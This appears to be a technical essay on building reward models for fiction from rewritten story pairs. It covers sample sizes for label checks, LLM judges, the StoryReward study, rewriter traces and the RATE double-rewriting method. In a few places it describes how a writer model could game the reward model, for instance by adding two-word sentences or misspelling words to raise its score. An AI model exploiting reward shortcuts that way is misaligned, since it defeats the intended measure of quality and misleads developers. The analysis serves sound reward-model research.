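It is harder to confirm that readers like two versions equally than to show that they prefer one. If 100 readers split evenly, the true share who prefer the source text could be between about 40% and 60%. Narrowing that range to 45–55% takes about 385 votes. No developer will collect that many for one pair, but developers can pool votes from a whole batch. However, a batch in which half the rewrites are clearly better and half are clearly worse also averages 50%.

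The votes within each pair help expose this. Five readers who choose at random will all pick the same version about 6% of the time. If 20 pairs in a batch of 100 get a unanimous vote, some of those pairs are not ties.

### How many pairs to check

Developers tend to check too few pairs. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) observe in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* that annotation projects usually don't justify their sample sizes, which are often small.

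Suppose a developer has 30,000 labelled pairs, checks 20 at random and finds all 20 correct. (The check on StoryReward, which the next section discusses, also used 20 samples.) If a share p of all the labels is correct, the chance of this result is p²⁰. That chance is 0.05 when p is 0.861, so the one-sided 95% lower bound on accuracy is about 86%. About 14% of the labels, or roughly 4,200, could still be wrong.

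| Checks, all correct | Highest error rate still plausible | Wrong labels possible in 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 7,800 |
| 20 | 13.9% | 4,200 |
| 59 | 4.95% | 1,500 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 300 |

Ruling out an error rate above 5% therefore requires checking 59 pairs and finding no errors, or 93 pairs and finding only one. In the study of entertainment news, nine of the ten articles were correct, which puts the lower bound on accuracy at only 61%. Klie and colleagues recommend an exact formula that accounts for sampling without replacement. It matters for small batches but makes almost no difference when sampling 59 pairs from 30,000.

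Many good batches fail if the sample must contain no errors. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a sample of 59 has no errors only 55% of the time. Klie and colleagues suggest acceptance sampling, a method from factory inspection that limits the risk of both accepting a bad batch and rejecting a good one. For example, the developer could check 181 pairs and accept the batch if no more than four are wrong. A batch with 5% errors would then pass less than 5% of the time, and a batch with 1% errors would pass about 96% of the time. They found that acceptance sampling can need up to 50% fewer checks than estimating the error rate with similar guarantees.

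The arithmetic assumes a random sample. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), two people examined 80 rewritten abstracts from two deliberately chosen models. The paper states that this shows which kinds of change recur, not how often they occur across all its models. Each target feature also needs its own sample. If a developer spreads 59 checks over four features, each gets about 15, and 15 clean checks rule out only error rates above 18%.

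The arithmetic also holds only if the checker recognises every wrong label. If readers catch only half of the errors, ruling out a true error rate above 5% takes 119 clean checks instead of 59. Each quality check also needs more than one reading. With five readers per pair, 59 checks require 295 readings.

### Can a language model do the reading?

Given those numbers, a developer will want to use a language model for the quality test as well. The model should at least be able to tell a story from nonsense. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this by showing seven small language models from two families a story alongside the same words in random order. Two were base models and five had further training. Asked which text was better, every model chose the real story at least 88% of the time. Asked which was more creative, all five models with further training failed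 the test, and one of them chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. Asking which text is better is clearly safer, at least for models of this size.

A model that passes that test may still miss the finer damage a rewrite does. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) took passages from five famous novels and made six damaged versions of each by hand, including one with simpler vocabulary and one with no imagery. The language model DeepSeek R1 scored every version out of 10 in five runs, and a second model, QwQ, scored them once.

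| Damage | Points lost, DeepSeek R1 | Points lost, QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler vocabulary | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Imagery removed | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Rhythm flattened | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Generic voice | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Simpler sentence structure | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| All of these | 5.64 | 3.80 |

The effect of a rewrite varied widely between authors, which the averages don't show. Making the voice generic lowered Virginia Woolf's score by 5.7 points and George Orwell's by 0.4. Flattening the rhythm lowered F. Scott Fitzgerald's score by 5.4 points and Toni Morrison's by 0.2. Applying one instruction to a thousand stories can therefore produce some pairs that are nearly tied and others in which the rewrite is much worse. The developer has to label each pair individually, or at least label groups of similar source texts separately.

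The small loss for vocabulary is a reason to doubt the checker. DeepSeek R1's explanations often cited precise word choice as a strength, but its scores barely fell when Moëll replaced the precise words. In another part of the study, its scores for the same text had an average standard deviation of 0.33 points between runs, so a single score could easily miss a loss of 0.41 points. If a developer treated scores within half a point of each other as ties, many vocabulary rewrites would pass whether or not readers minded the changes.

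It is also possible that readers wouldn't mind the changes. Moëll collected no human judgments, so we can't determine whether the model overlooked damage or there was none. The passages are also famous. DeepSeek R1 had already recognised the three that Moëll also used in the other part of the study, and a model that recognises *Beloved* may give it a high score whatever the words are.

The edits were not cleanly separated either. Both the rhythm edit and the structure edit break up sentences, and the printed example of simpler vocabulary changes "spiteful" to "mean" but also drops the children from the scene. QwQ's figures come from one run, in which scores fell less for passages with every kind of damage than for those with only a generic voice (though one voice score is missing). The ranking of vocabulary below voice and structure held for both models and is the most reliable result, but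 the exact sizes of the drops are much less certain.

A language model is still useful for finding gross failures, and a person should look at any pair where its score drops by three points. But the developer learns little about the wording from a score that doesn't drop.

### Whose judgment makes two versions equal?

Human readers also disagree, partly in predictable ways. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 writers, nearly all from graduate creative-writing programmes, to imitate well-known authors in excerpts of 200 to 450 words. Language models wrote excerpts from the same content descriptions. The writers, serving as expert judges, and 131 lay readers then judged the excerpts without knowing which ones came from a machine. No writer judged their own work.

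When the models worked from a prompt alone, a majority of experts preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of pairs, while a majority of lay readers did so in 44.0%. The experts also agreed with one another far more than the lay readers did, scoring 0.41 to 0.67 compared with 0.07 to 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The lay readers' result is fairly close to a tie, but they agreed with each other so little that it is hard to tell whether they liked both versions equally or were close to guessing. To help separate the two cases, the developer can mix in a few hidden control pairs with an obvious answer, such as a story and the same story with its paragraphs shuffled, and ignore the votes of readers who get these wrong.

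The two groups also gave different reasons. Lay readers praised text that flowed and was easy to follow, and one complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for long sentences, were unbearably long. Experts wrote about point of view, characters' inner lives and particular images, and marked down repetition and overwriting. Counterfactual rewrites change these same features, so when a rewrite makes a long-winded narrator plainer, lay readers may consider it an improvement while experts consider it a loss.

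Experts and lay readers don't always disagree. For 30 of the authors, Chakrabarty and Dhillon fine-tuned GPT-4o on each author's books. Both groups then preferred the model's excerpts, experts in 62.2% of pairs and lay readers in 68.9%. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that fine-tuning removed the clichés and ornate phrasing by which experts had recognised AI prose. If so, the two groups should differ most on pairs in which one version adds clichés or ornate phrasing.

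Higher agreement makes expert labels easier to reproduce, but not necessarily right for everyone. These experts were mostly between 25 and 35, lived in the United States and had trained in similar programmes. Even when the writer model is meant for lay readers, it makes sense to call a pair a tie only if experts also find no loss, because they are more likely to notice damage to the voice. Rewrites are easy to produce, so pairs on which experts and lay readers disagree can be discarded.

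### When the feature and the quality move together

Sometimes checking leaves no adequate set of pairs. Nik Khah and Bahreini studied whether language models prefer predictable stories, and for a follow-up experiment they needed pairs that differed in predictability but not in quality. They measured predictability as the average surprise per token, which is low when another language model can easily guess each next token. Zephyr, a small model with 7 billion parameters, wrote the stories. Before recording any ratings, they required every less predictable story to score at least 3 out of 5 for coherence and fit to the prompt in a blind reading, and the median score to be at least 4.

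First they asked the model for an improbable story, but only 11 of 29 pairs moved in the intended direction, so this method failed the test of the target feature. Next they raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely words more often. Surprise rose in 19 of 20 pairs, but the four stories they read scored 2, 3, 4 and 4, while the other story in each pair scored 5. In the worst one, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, has not existed for centuries.

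Finally, they paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability. The less predictable ones scored 4.5, 1, 2 and 4, so this method failed too. The way they chose the pairs also exaggerated the difference in surprise, which was 0.260 on the tokens used to choose them but 0.176 on the remaining tokens. A developer who keeps only the rewrites that a style classifier scores highest can exaggerate the difference in the same way, and can check for this by measuring the kept pairs again with a different classifier.

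Nik Khah and Bahreini did not run a judge on the pairs, because a judge that preferred the predictable stories might have preferred them for their coherence. The same ambiguity would apply to a reward model trained on such pairs. The evidence is thin, with two raters (the researchers themselves), eight pairs and a weak writer model. It also comes from new stories, whereas a rewriter starts from a text that is already coherent. They think the experiment needs a stronger writer model or human-written stories that people have rated for quality.

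## StoryReward: rewritten stories as negatives on a large scale

Xia, Peng and colleagues at Tsinghua University (2026) have already trained a reward model, StoryReward, using about 30,000 machine rewrites of human stories as negatives, with much less checking than this. Their paper, *StoryAlign*, is the closest published trial of rewriting as a way to train a reward for fiction. On StoryRMB, a benchmark they also built, the better of their two reward models scored higher than all the existing models in their main comparison, and the rewrites appear to have helped. But in each rewriting pair, the chosen story was written by a person and the rejected one was a machine rewrite, so StoryReward could have learned to recognise good stories, human stories or some mixture of the two.

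### Four sources of pairs

Xia and colleagues collected human stories from Douban, a Chinese literary platform, and from WritingPrompts, a dataset drawn from the same Reddit forum as LitBench. The full training set has 93,729 pairs, and its stories average 2,802 words.

| Source | Pairs | Chosen text | Rejected text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human stories | about 6,000 | The one with more readers | The one with fewer readers |
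| Rewriting | about 30,000 | A human story | A language model's rewrite of it |
| Human-guided continuation | about 10,000 | A model's story, written with a human story as a guide | A model's story, written without the guide |
| Two model stories | the rest, about 48,000 | The one from the larger model, or the one a larger model preferred | The other |

The pairs of human stories come from Douban. Each pair shares a genre label or comes from one author's column, and GPT-4o wrote a premise that could have led to both stories. Readership, like upvotes, is a rough proxy for quality. The pairs of model stories use models of different sizes, such as Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, on the assumption that the larger model writes or judges better.

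Only the rewriting pairs set human prose against machine prose. In every other source, either people wrote both texts or machines did.

### The rewriting prompts

Xia and colleagues say they deliberately lowered quality by altering characters' motives, changing key plot points, breaking the causal logic or simplifying the language. But the ten example prompts they publish contain no instruction to make anything worse. The table groups these prompts and adds the condition under which "worse" would be the right label.

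| What the model has to do | Prompts | The result is worse if |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the beginning, middle or ending to match another part in style, with consistent motives | 3 | the model fails at the task |
| Rewrite the beginning, middle or ending to fit the emotional tone elsewhere in the story | 3 | the story needed the contrast |
| Change the emotional tone but keep the events | 1 | the old tone suited the events better |
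| Change only the final scene and outcome | 1 | the story had prepared for the old ending |
| Make plain narration "more evocative, poetic, and rhythmical" | 1 | the plainness was right for the story |
| Add the characters' thoughts and inner conflicts | 1 | the story depends on leaving them out |

Three of the prompts call for consistent motives, although altering motives was one of the stated aims. None calls for simpler language, and one calls for the opposite. These are only examples, so the full set may include harsher prompts.

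The prompt about changing the outcome best fits the stated aim, because a new ending can easily contradict what came before. The last two prompts are harder to defend. If a model added the father's inner conflicts to the passage about the boat, "worse" would be the right label, because the child narrator can't know them. But in an amateur story that lists events without hinting at why anyone acts, the same instruction might fix the main fault. The poetic prompt produces pairs in which plain prose is labeled better than ornate prose, even if the ornament helped. If the ten prompts contributed equally, about 3,000 pairs would come from the poetic prompt.

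The label could still be right, because a model can try to improve a story and still weaken it. Xia and colleagues assume that human stories are generally better. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experts would often have agreed with that assumption, but their lay readers would not, and the human writers in that study had more training than the typical contributor to a story website. Xia and colleagues checked their assumption on 20 samples, two per published prompt, which is too few to rule out thousands of false labels.

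Mechanical damage is a safer way to make a story worse. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains a model to comment on stories, uses 326 short stories that Rashkin and colleagues damaged in three ways. They translated the text into another language and back to harm its grammar and tone, swapped sentences to disturb the order of events, and deleted sentences to remove context. Swapping and deleting leave only the author's own words, so a reward model can't identify the rejected version by its machine prose. However, the stories average just 62 words, and the damage is crude. Current writer models seldom put sentences in the wrong order, so a reward model trained on such pairs would mostly learn to detect faults that rarely occur.

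### Results on StoryRMB

StoryRMB has 1,133 items, each with a premise and four stories. A reward model gets an item right if it gives its highest score to the story marked as best, so guessing would score 25%.

In 624 items, language models wrote all four stories, and four other language models ranked them. In the 230 items where these rankings differed greatly, human annotators ranked the stories. In the other 394, annotators reviewed the models' combined ranking and kept it if they couldn't decide.

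Each of the remaining items has one human story from WritingPrompts and three machine stories. Xia and colleagues started with 600 of these items, treated the human story as the best, and asked annotators only to confirm this. They dropped the 91 items that annotators were unsure about, leaving 509. (The paper's introduction mentions only about 250 human stories, but 509 and 624 add up to the published total.) To confirm the ranking, annotators presumably had to know which story was human, and Haverals and Martin's swapped-label experiment showed how much that knowledge can sway a reader.

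Xia and colleagues trained two versions of StoryReward, one from Qwen3-8B and one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table also includes two imaginary models, explained below.

| Model | Accuracy on StoryRMB, % |
|---|---|
| StoryReward-Qwen | 75.0 |
| GPT-4o | 66.3 |
| Grok-3 | 62.4 |
| StoryReward-Llama | 61.4 |
| *Always picks the human story, otherwise guesses* | *58.7* |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 56.8 |
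| Qwen3-8B, before training | 53.5 |
| ArmoRM, the best existing reward model tested | 49.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before training | 24.3 |
| QRM, the worst existing reward model tested | 14.9 |
| *Never picks the human story, otherwise guesses* | *13.8* |

Training raised the Qwen version's score by 21.5 points and the Llama version's by 37.1. The paper says both achieve the best results, but GPT-4o and Grok-3 scored higher than the Llama version. Those two models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models might do better.

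### How far a detector of human prose would get

In all 509 items that contain a human story, the human story is the right answer. A model that recognised human prose and knew nothing else about stories would get all 509 right. On the other 624 it would guess and get about 156 right, so its accuracy would be

(509 + 156) / 1,133 = 58.7%

This imaginary detector would beat Gemini-2.5-Pro and every existing reward model in the comparison, and it would come within three points of StoryReward-Llama.

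Detecting machine prose is not hard for a reward model. In *ReMoDetect* (2024), an ordinary reward model's scores separated GPT-4's stories from human ones on WritingPrompts with an AUROC of 92.8%. AUROC is the chance that the scores rank a random machine story and a random human story in the expected order. Fast-DetectGPT, a method designed for detection, reached 96.1%.

Existing reward models seem to use this information in the wrong direction on StoryRMB. Xia and colleagues found that they tended to favour machine stories and did much worse on items that included a human story. QRM's 14.9% is well below chance and close to the score of a model that never picked the human story. The rewriting pairs train the opposite preference, because the preferred text is always human.

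StoryReward-Qwen must have learned more than how to detect human stories. It got about 850 items right, so even if these included all 509 items with a human story, it got at least 341 of the 624 model-only items, or 55%. The same calculation for StoryReward-Llama gives a minimum of 187, or 30%, which is barely above chance. Its true figure is higher if it missed some human stories, but Xia and colleagues show the split only as a bar chart without percentages. They acknowledge that StoryReward is weaker on the model-only items, and suggest that it has trouble picking the best of several similar, competent machine stories.

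Another method in the paper may have done slightly better overall than StoryReward-Qwen. The researchers needed an automatic way to grade stories for a later experiment, so they tested an existing evaluation method on StoryRMB. It picked the right story in 94% of the model-only items and 54% of the items with a human story. Weighted by the number of items, its average is 76%, one point above StoryReward-Qwen, although the paper's main comparison doesn't include it. The 94% may partly reflect agreement with other language models' preferences, because language models proposed most of the model-only labels.

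### Replacing the rewrites

To measure what each source contributed, Xia and colleagues removed one source at a time and retrained the Qwen version. They replaced the removed pairs with the same number of pairs in which a larger model's story beat a smaller model's.

| Training data | Coherence | Creativity | Characterisation | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four sources | 77.5 | 78.8 | 71.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 | 75.0 |
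| Without pairs of human stories | 82.3 | 70.4 | 78.6 | 68.9 | 75.0 | 73.9 |
| Without human-guided continuation | 81.5 | 70.4 | 76.2 | 67.1 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Without rewriting | 73.4 | 68.1 | 71.3 | 65.2 | 68.7 | 69.9 |

The columns group the items by the quality that most clearly set the best story apart. The averages in the lower three rows don't quite match the other columns. Weighting each column by its number of items gives 75.0 for the top row, as reported, but 75.0, 73.7 and 69.4 for the lower three. By those figures, the pairs of human stories made no difference overall, and the rewrites still mattered most.

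Without the rewrites, the score fell by 5.1 points, or about 58 items, which is more than chance in the choice of test items would likely produce. The other two losses are small enough to be chance. So on this benchmark, 30,000 human stories paired with rewrites helped more than 30,000 pairs from larger and smaller models.

The experiment can't show why accuracy fell, because removing the rewrites took away both examples of flawed storytelling and 30,000 cases in which human prose was ranked above machine prose. If all 58 lost items were among the 509 with a human story, accuracy would have dropped by 11 points on those and not at all on the rest. Xia and colleagues don't report this ablation separately for the two kinds of item. They could also have trained on pairs made by having a model damage its own stories. Both texts would then be machine prose, so any gain would have to come from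 the damage.

The altered motives in the rewrites may not have taught StoryReward much about character, since removing the rewrites lowered its characterisation score by only 0.3 points. Creativity fell by 10.7 and fluency by 9.0. Those two scores also fell when the researchers removed either of the other sources that draw on human writing, while the other three rose. Exposure to human prose may therefore help with creativity and fluency, whatever form the pairs take, but a single set of runs is weak evidence for either conclusion.

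### The attempt that failed

Before switching to human-guided continuations, Xia and colleagues used the original human stories as the chosen texts and a model's own stories as the rejected ones. Training converged quickly, but the reward model scored below 30% on StoryRMB, close to guessing. They suggest that human and machine stories differ so much on the surface that the reward model learned to rely on those differences and ignored quality.

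That explanation is probably right, but it doesn't account for the score. A model that recognised human prose in general would have reached about 59%. If the failed model guessed on the model-only items, a total below 30% means it picked the human story in at most 36% of the others. Its shortcut therefore hardly worked on the benchmark's human stories. It may have learned something narrower, such as the formatting of one website or the way a continuation starts in the middle of a plot. Prompting the benchmark's models to write like a thoughtful novelist and not like an AI may also have made recognition harder.

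In the replacement design, a language model writes both stories, with the human story as a guide only for the chosen one. This removes the contrast between human and machine prose, and a check of 20 pairs supported the assumption that the guided version was better. However, the pairs are less controlled than the paper's description of identical premises and prompts implies. In the published templates, the guided model gets a title and the opening of the human story, which it must rewrite and extend while preserving the plot. The unguided model gets only the title, so the two stories can differ in plot, characters and setting.

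The guided template also lets the model improve the wording and make the story more vivid. The rewriting prompt about inner conflicts also aims for a more vivid text, but its output is used as the rejected story. More vivid stories are therefore sometimes preferred and sometimes rejected in StoryReward's training data, which may have limited any over-correction against vividness. Nothing in the paper suggests that the researchers planned this, and they don't measure either effect.

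In the rewriting pairs, only the rejected story contains machine prose, so a reward model can predict the label by detecting it. Xia and colleagues blamed this same feature for the failure. They argue that limiting the rewrite, for instance to the ending, prevents trivial differences between the two stories. If only the ending changes, the rest of both texts can be identical, which leaves the reward model fewer cues, but the machine prose in the ending is still enough to predict the label. The poetic prompt and the one about inner conflicts cover a whole passage, so the two stories share even less of the author's wording.

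### A taste for uneven sentences

Xia and colleagues found one surface feature that StoryReward may be using. They measured the kurtosis of sentence lengths in the stories each reward model selected:

kurtosis = E[(X − μ)⁴] / σ⁴ − 3

X is the length of a sentence, μ the average length, σ the standard deviation, and E the average over all sentences in the story. The fourth power gives extreme lengths great weight. Nine sentences of ten words and one of forty have a kurtosis of 5.1. Sentences that alternate between five and fifteen words have a kurtosis of −2, even though the length changes with every sentence. A high value therefore indicates that a few sentences are much longer or shorter than the rest, which the researchers regard as typical of human writing.

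The stories that StoryReward-Qwen selected had an average kurtosis of 1.006, 11.8% above the right answers' 0.900 and the largest excess among the reward models tested. Two other models selected stories with average kurtosis 15.6% and 23.6% below that of the right answers. Xia and colleagues suspect that StoryReward learned from its human training stories to treat uneven sentence lengths as a sign of quality.

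The excess was slightly larger among its wrong choices (12.8%) than among its correct ones (10.7%), as one would expect if the model were using a shortcut. But both figures use the average of all right answers as the baseline. Comparing each wrong choice with the right answer to the same premise would be more informative, because some premises may lead to more uneven prose. Even then, a correlation would not show that the reward model responds to sentence length itself. If it does, a writer model trained on it could raise its score by adding a two-word sentence to every paragraph.

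### Choosing among machine stories

The best evidence that StoryReward learned something about quality comes from tests that used no human-written stories. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises. Two annotators independently ranked the stories for each premise, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. Each reward model then picked one of the 16, and the model whose pick had the higher human ranking won.

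Against each of five existing reward models, StoryReward-Qwen won 68% to 75% of the comparisons and lost 14% to 26%. In the rest, both models had picked the same story. StoryReward-Llama won 63% to 75% and lost 20% to 31%. In a similar test on prompts from EQ-Bench, a smaller Llama model wrote the stories, and the researchers graded the picks with the automatic method that had scored 94% on model-only items. StoryReward-Qwen's picks averaged 2.72 and StoryReward-Llama's 2.51, while the other reward models' picks averaged between 2.24 and 2.36.

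A detector that always chose the human story would be useless here, but a preference for human-like prose could still help StoryReward pick the least mechanical of the 16 finished stories. Readers may well like that story best, in which case the preference does no harm. Training a writer model on the score would be riskier, because the model could learn to imitate whichever surface habits StoryReward associates with human authors. Xia and colleagues did not try this. Neither test included a version of StoryReward trained without the rewrites, so StoryReward's wins are evidence for the training set as a whole and not for the rewrites in particular.

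## Traces left by the rewriting model: detection and correction

In StoryReward's rewriting pairs, a language model had rewritten every rejected story and none of the chosen ones. If the model tended to add commas, the story with more commas was the rejected one in most pairs. An unintended regularity of this kind in the rewriting model's output is called a rewriter trace, or synthesis artefact. The target feature is a weaker clue to the label, because some source texts are already ornate and some rewrites barely differ from their source.

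The linear example shows where this leads. Add a property m, which is 1 if a text has passed through the rewriting model and 0 if it hasn't, with its own weight t:

r = a·q + b·v + t·m

As before, a = 1, and an ornate rewrite adds two units of ornateness without changing quality. The developer labels the rewrite as worse, and training continues until the reward model gives the source text a 90% chance of winning. The source must then score 2.2 points higher, so −2b − t = 2.2. The data also contain the crossed pair from earlier, an excellent ornate story against a mediocre plain one, both by people. Readers' choices on that pair require b = 0, so t must be −2.2. The reward model fits both pairs, but it has learned only to penalise rewriting from the rewritten pair. Crossed pairs between human stories constrain b, but no pair in the data would correct t, because no chosen text has m = 1.

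In real text, m stands for dozens of small habits, and a writer model can drop them one at a time. For example, if the rewriting model corrected spelling mistakes, misspellings would distinguish the chosen texts, and a writer model could raise its score by misspelling a few words. A tie label does less damage, since it requires only 2b + t = 0. As with any leak, though, a penalty for traces can mask a remaining bonus for ornateness.

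### What rewriting leaves in a text

A simple program can count many of these traces. When van Nuenen asked three models to improve personal accounts averaging 244 words, commas rose by 67%, from about 8 to 13 per text, and the share of texts with at least one dash went from 26% to 72%. Contractions fell by 31%, and a standard measure of vocabulary diversity rose by 53%. GPT-5.4 and Gemini merged clauses and used four or five fewer sentences per account, while Claude split them and used nine more. The rewrites were also more alike than the originals. In Claude's, 45 of 58 features varied less from text to text.

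There is less evidence from fiction. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, took 200 human texts from each of five sources, including r/WritingPrompts, and had three open models edit every text under 31 prompts. They compared 273,420 edited texts with the originals on 14 features. Text that a model wrote from scratch had a more varied vocabulary than human text and higher entropy (a more even spread of word frequencies). Editing made vocabulary only slightly more varied and lowered entropy. Its largest effect was on lexical density, the share of words that carry content rather than grammar. The results combine stories with encyclopedia articles, how-to pages, scientific abstracts and forum answers, so they don't show how editing affects stories alone.

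Models also leave different traces. *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (2026) cites work by Sun and colleagues (2025), who told five chat models apart with 97.1% accuracy and still found the signal after paraphrase, translation or summary. *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026) reports distinct patterns for individual models in book-length text. A rewrite therefore carries both a drift that many models share and patterns specific to the model that produced it, and the two need different corrections.

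### Testing for traces

To measure how well the traces predict the label, the developer can train a classifier to label single texts from the rewriting pairs as "chosen" or "rejected", without access to the other version. Both versions of a story must be on the same side of the split between training and test data, or the classifier may recognise the story. Accuracy above the 50% expected by chance doesn't prove that there are traces, because the target feature also helps to predict the label. The developer can therefore compare the result with that of a second classifier, trained only on the measured target feature. If ornateness alone predicts 70% of labels and the full text predicts 97%, something else in the text accounts for the difference.

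In Shan and colleagues' experiments, the 14 simple features separated edited text well from machine-generated text but much less well from human text. Neural detectors were better at detecting whether text had been edited at all. A developer should therefore use a neural classifier for the score and a simple one afterwards to identify the trace. When a rewrite changes only a few sentences of a long story, the classifier should get only those sentences, since *StoryScope* notes that partial machine edits are harder to detect.

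The next test uses placebo rewrites, in which the same model rewrites the source text under the same rules but leaves the target feature unchanged, so that only rewriter traces differ. A sound reward model should, on average, give placebos and their sources the same score. In the linear example, the average difference would be t, or −2.2.

Van Nuenen's bare instruction to rewrite the story comes close to a placebo, and it changed the style slightly more than asking for improvement did. But it also made the vocabulary richer, so it could not serve as a placebo for vocabulary. The developer therefore has to measure the target feature in the placebos too. The placebos should also be edited as heavily as the counterfactual rewrites. Shan and colleagues measure the amount of editing as the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the longer text. They asked for edits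 of 30%, 50% or 70% but relied on the measured figure, because the model may not edit as much as requested, or may edit more. If blind readers prefer the source to the placebo, a difference in score between the two may be justified.

*CraftAlign* (2026) uses a similar design for machine-written stories. Three sets of rewrites share one prompt, which asks for a more polished, human-sounding story at 85–115% of the original length and forbids changes to the plot, characters or ending. One set also receives guidance selected by the paper's method, another receives the same number of randomly selected changes, and the last receives no guidance. Unlike an ordinary placebo, the random set controls for the number of instructions. Because the shared prompt asks for polish, even the unguided rewrites are not neutral.

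The last test uses new pairs produced from the same instruction by a rewriting model that contributed nothing to the training data. If the reward model gets 95% of the original model's pairs right but only 70% of the new model's, it has probably learned the original model's signature. If its accuracy stays the same, it may still depend on drift that both models share. A few hundred rewrites by people would help check for this.

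### RATE: rewriting twice

A placebo measures traces separately from the target feature. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, found a way to subtract traces when measuring how strongly a reward model responds to a feature. RATE stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, and the quantity it estimates is the average treatment effect, a term from the study of cause and effect:

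ATE = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

R is the reward and X is the prompt. Y(1) is a text with the feature, Y(0) is an otherwise identical text without it, and E is the average over prompts and texts. Only one of the two versions exists for any story, so a rewriting model has to write the other.

Comparing ornate stories with plain ones from a dataset would be simpler, but it would also measure the effects of whatever else tends to accompany ornateness. Comparing each source text with its rewrite avoids that problem, but the rewrite's score differs from a perfect counterfactual's by some error. Nobody can measure this error directly, because the perfect counterfactual doesn't exist.

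Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite the text twice and ignore the score of the source text. If Re(y, w) is a rewrite of text y into version w, the effect of ornateness is

for a plain source: R(Re(y, ornate)) − R(Re(Re(y, ornate), plain))

for an ornate source: R(Re(Re(y, plain), ornate)) − R(Re(y, plain))

Both texts in each comparison have passed through the rewriting model, so any correction it always makes appears in both and cancels out.

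Suppose a plain story scores 2.0, its ornate rewrite 2.6, and the version rewritten back to plain 2.4. The apparent effect of ornateness is 0.6. But the first and last texts are both plain, so the 0.4 difference between them must come from traces, which leaves 0.2 for ornateness. The second row of the table shows the scores the same reward model would give if the source were ornate.

| Source text | Score of the source | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect by single rewriting | Effect by double rewriting |
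|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2.0 | 2.6 (ornate) | 2.4 (plain) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Ornate | 2.2 | 2.4 (plain) | 2.6 (ornate) | −0.2 | 0.2 |

Single rewriting makes ornateness look valuable in one row and harmful in the other. With equal numbers of plain and ornate sources, the two errors cancel and the average is 0.2. With nine plain sources for every ornate one, the average is 0.52. Double rewriting gives 0.2 for any mix.

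### Why the errors cancel

The proof divides a text's properties into three groups. W is the target feature, Z covers everything that rewriting never changes, such as the topic, and ξ covers everything that it might change, such as punctuation. The proof makes two assumptions:

1. The changes to ξ come from the same distribution whichever way the rewrite goes. A model that corrects typos when making a text ornate is just as likely to correct them when making it plain.
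2. The reward is a sum, R = R₁(W, Z) + R₂(ξ), so that good punctuation is worth the same whatever else is in the text.

For any one text, the expected difference between the two rewrites is then

[R₁(1, Z) + E R₂(ξ)] − [R₁(0, Z) + E R₂(ξ)] = R₁(1, Z) − R₁(0, Z)

This is the effect of the target feature alone. The cancellation holds only on average, so a result from one story means little. Reber and colleagues also report separate averages for texts that started with the feature and texts that started without it, and these can differ substantially. For example, removing ornament from an ornate story may lower its score by more or less than adding ornament to a plain story raises it.

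To test the method, Reber and colleagues used a case with a known answer. They took film reviews and a public reward model, FsfairX, and estimated the effect of starting a review with a vowel, which should be about zero. They then added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. GPT-4o, the rewriting model, corrected the typos without being asked. One such review scored −7.6. It scored −5.6 after being rewritten to start with a consonant, and still −5.6 after being rewritten again to start with a vowel. Single rewriting, which compares the original with the first rewrite, would give the vowel an effect of −2 points, while double rewriting, which compares the two rewrites, would give zero. Across the dataset, the double-rewriting estimate stayed near zero however many typos they added, while the other two estimates moved away from zero.

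A second experiment used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and length as the feature. Reber and colleagues raised the share of positive reviews that were long from 50% to 100%. As the share rose, the estimated effect of length changed when they simply compared long and short reviews, drifted slightly with single rewriting, and stayed flat with double rewriting. In a third experiment, on the helpfulness of chat answers, double rewriting again gave the steadiest estimates.

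When Reber and colleagues applied RATE to existing reward models, they found much smaller effects of length than simple comparisons did. They suggest that much of the reported length bias may be an artefact of how people measured it. They also examined a model by the company NCSOFT meant to correct several biases in FsfairX, including length. Its improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and it may have started to penalise complexity. A developer who corrects a story reward could use RATE to look for such side effects, although the texts in these experiments were all reviews, forum explanations or chat answers. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

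### Where stories strain the assumptions

Ornate rewrites of stories tend to be longer and plain ones shorter, so the error in length depends on the direction of the rewrite, which violates the first assumption. If the reward model gives 0.2 points for the extra length, length could account for the whole 0.2 in the worked example. Double rewriting can't reveal this, because the two rewrites differ in length as well as ornateness. The developer has to specify the same length in both instructions and check that the two sets of rewrites have the same average length.

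Traces also depend on the text being rewritten. In van Nuenen's study, contractions became much rarer in transcripts of speech but slightly more common in written recollections that were already formal. The model may likewise push a chatty narrator and a pompous one in opposite directions. The second rewrite also starts from text the model has already rewritten, so traces may accumulate. If the first pass added 0.3 points and the second another 0.1, ornateness would be worth 0.3 in the worked example instead of 0.2. One check is to rewrite the text a third time, back to ornate, and see whether it scores the same as the first rewrite.

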